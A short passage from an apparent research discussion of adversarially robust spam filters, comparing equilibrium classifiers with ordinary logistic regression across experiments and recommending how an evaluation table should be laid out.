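On real data, preparing for a stronger adversary does not always help. When Benfield and colleagues varied the similarity threshold, the median classifier was consistently worst at δ = 0.9, the setting that gives the adversary the most freedom. When the adversary could alter ten messages instead of one or two, the classifier did best in 2001 and 2006 but worse in 2002 and 2003. In the 2012 experiments, preparing for an attack hurt performance on the provider's mail more than it helped.

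For a real filter, the table should therefore have a column for unchanged later mail and at least one for an attack from a different source, such as a tool that rewrites whole messages. The rows should include ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression with a tuned offset, and an ordinary filter that is retrained regularly. If the equilibrium filter does better only against attacks generated by its own model, the simpler filter is the better choice.
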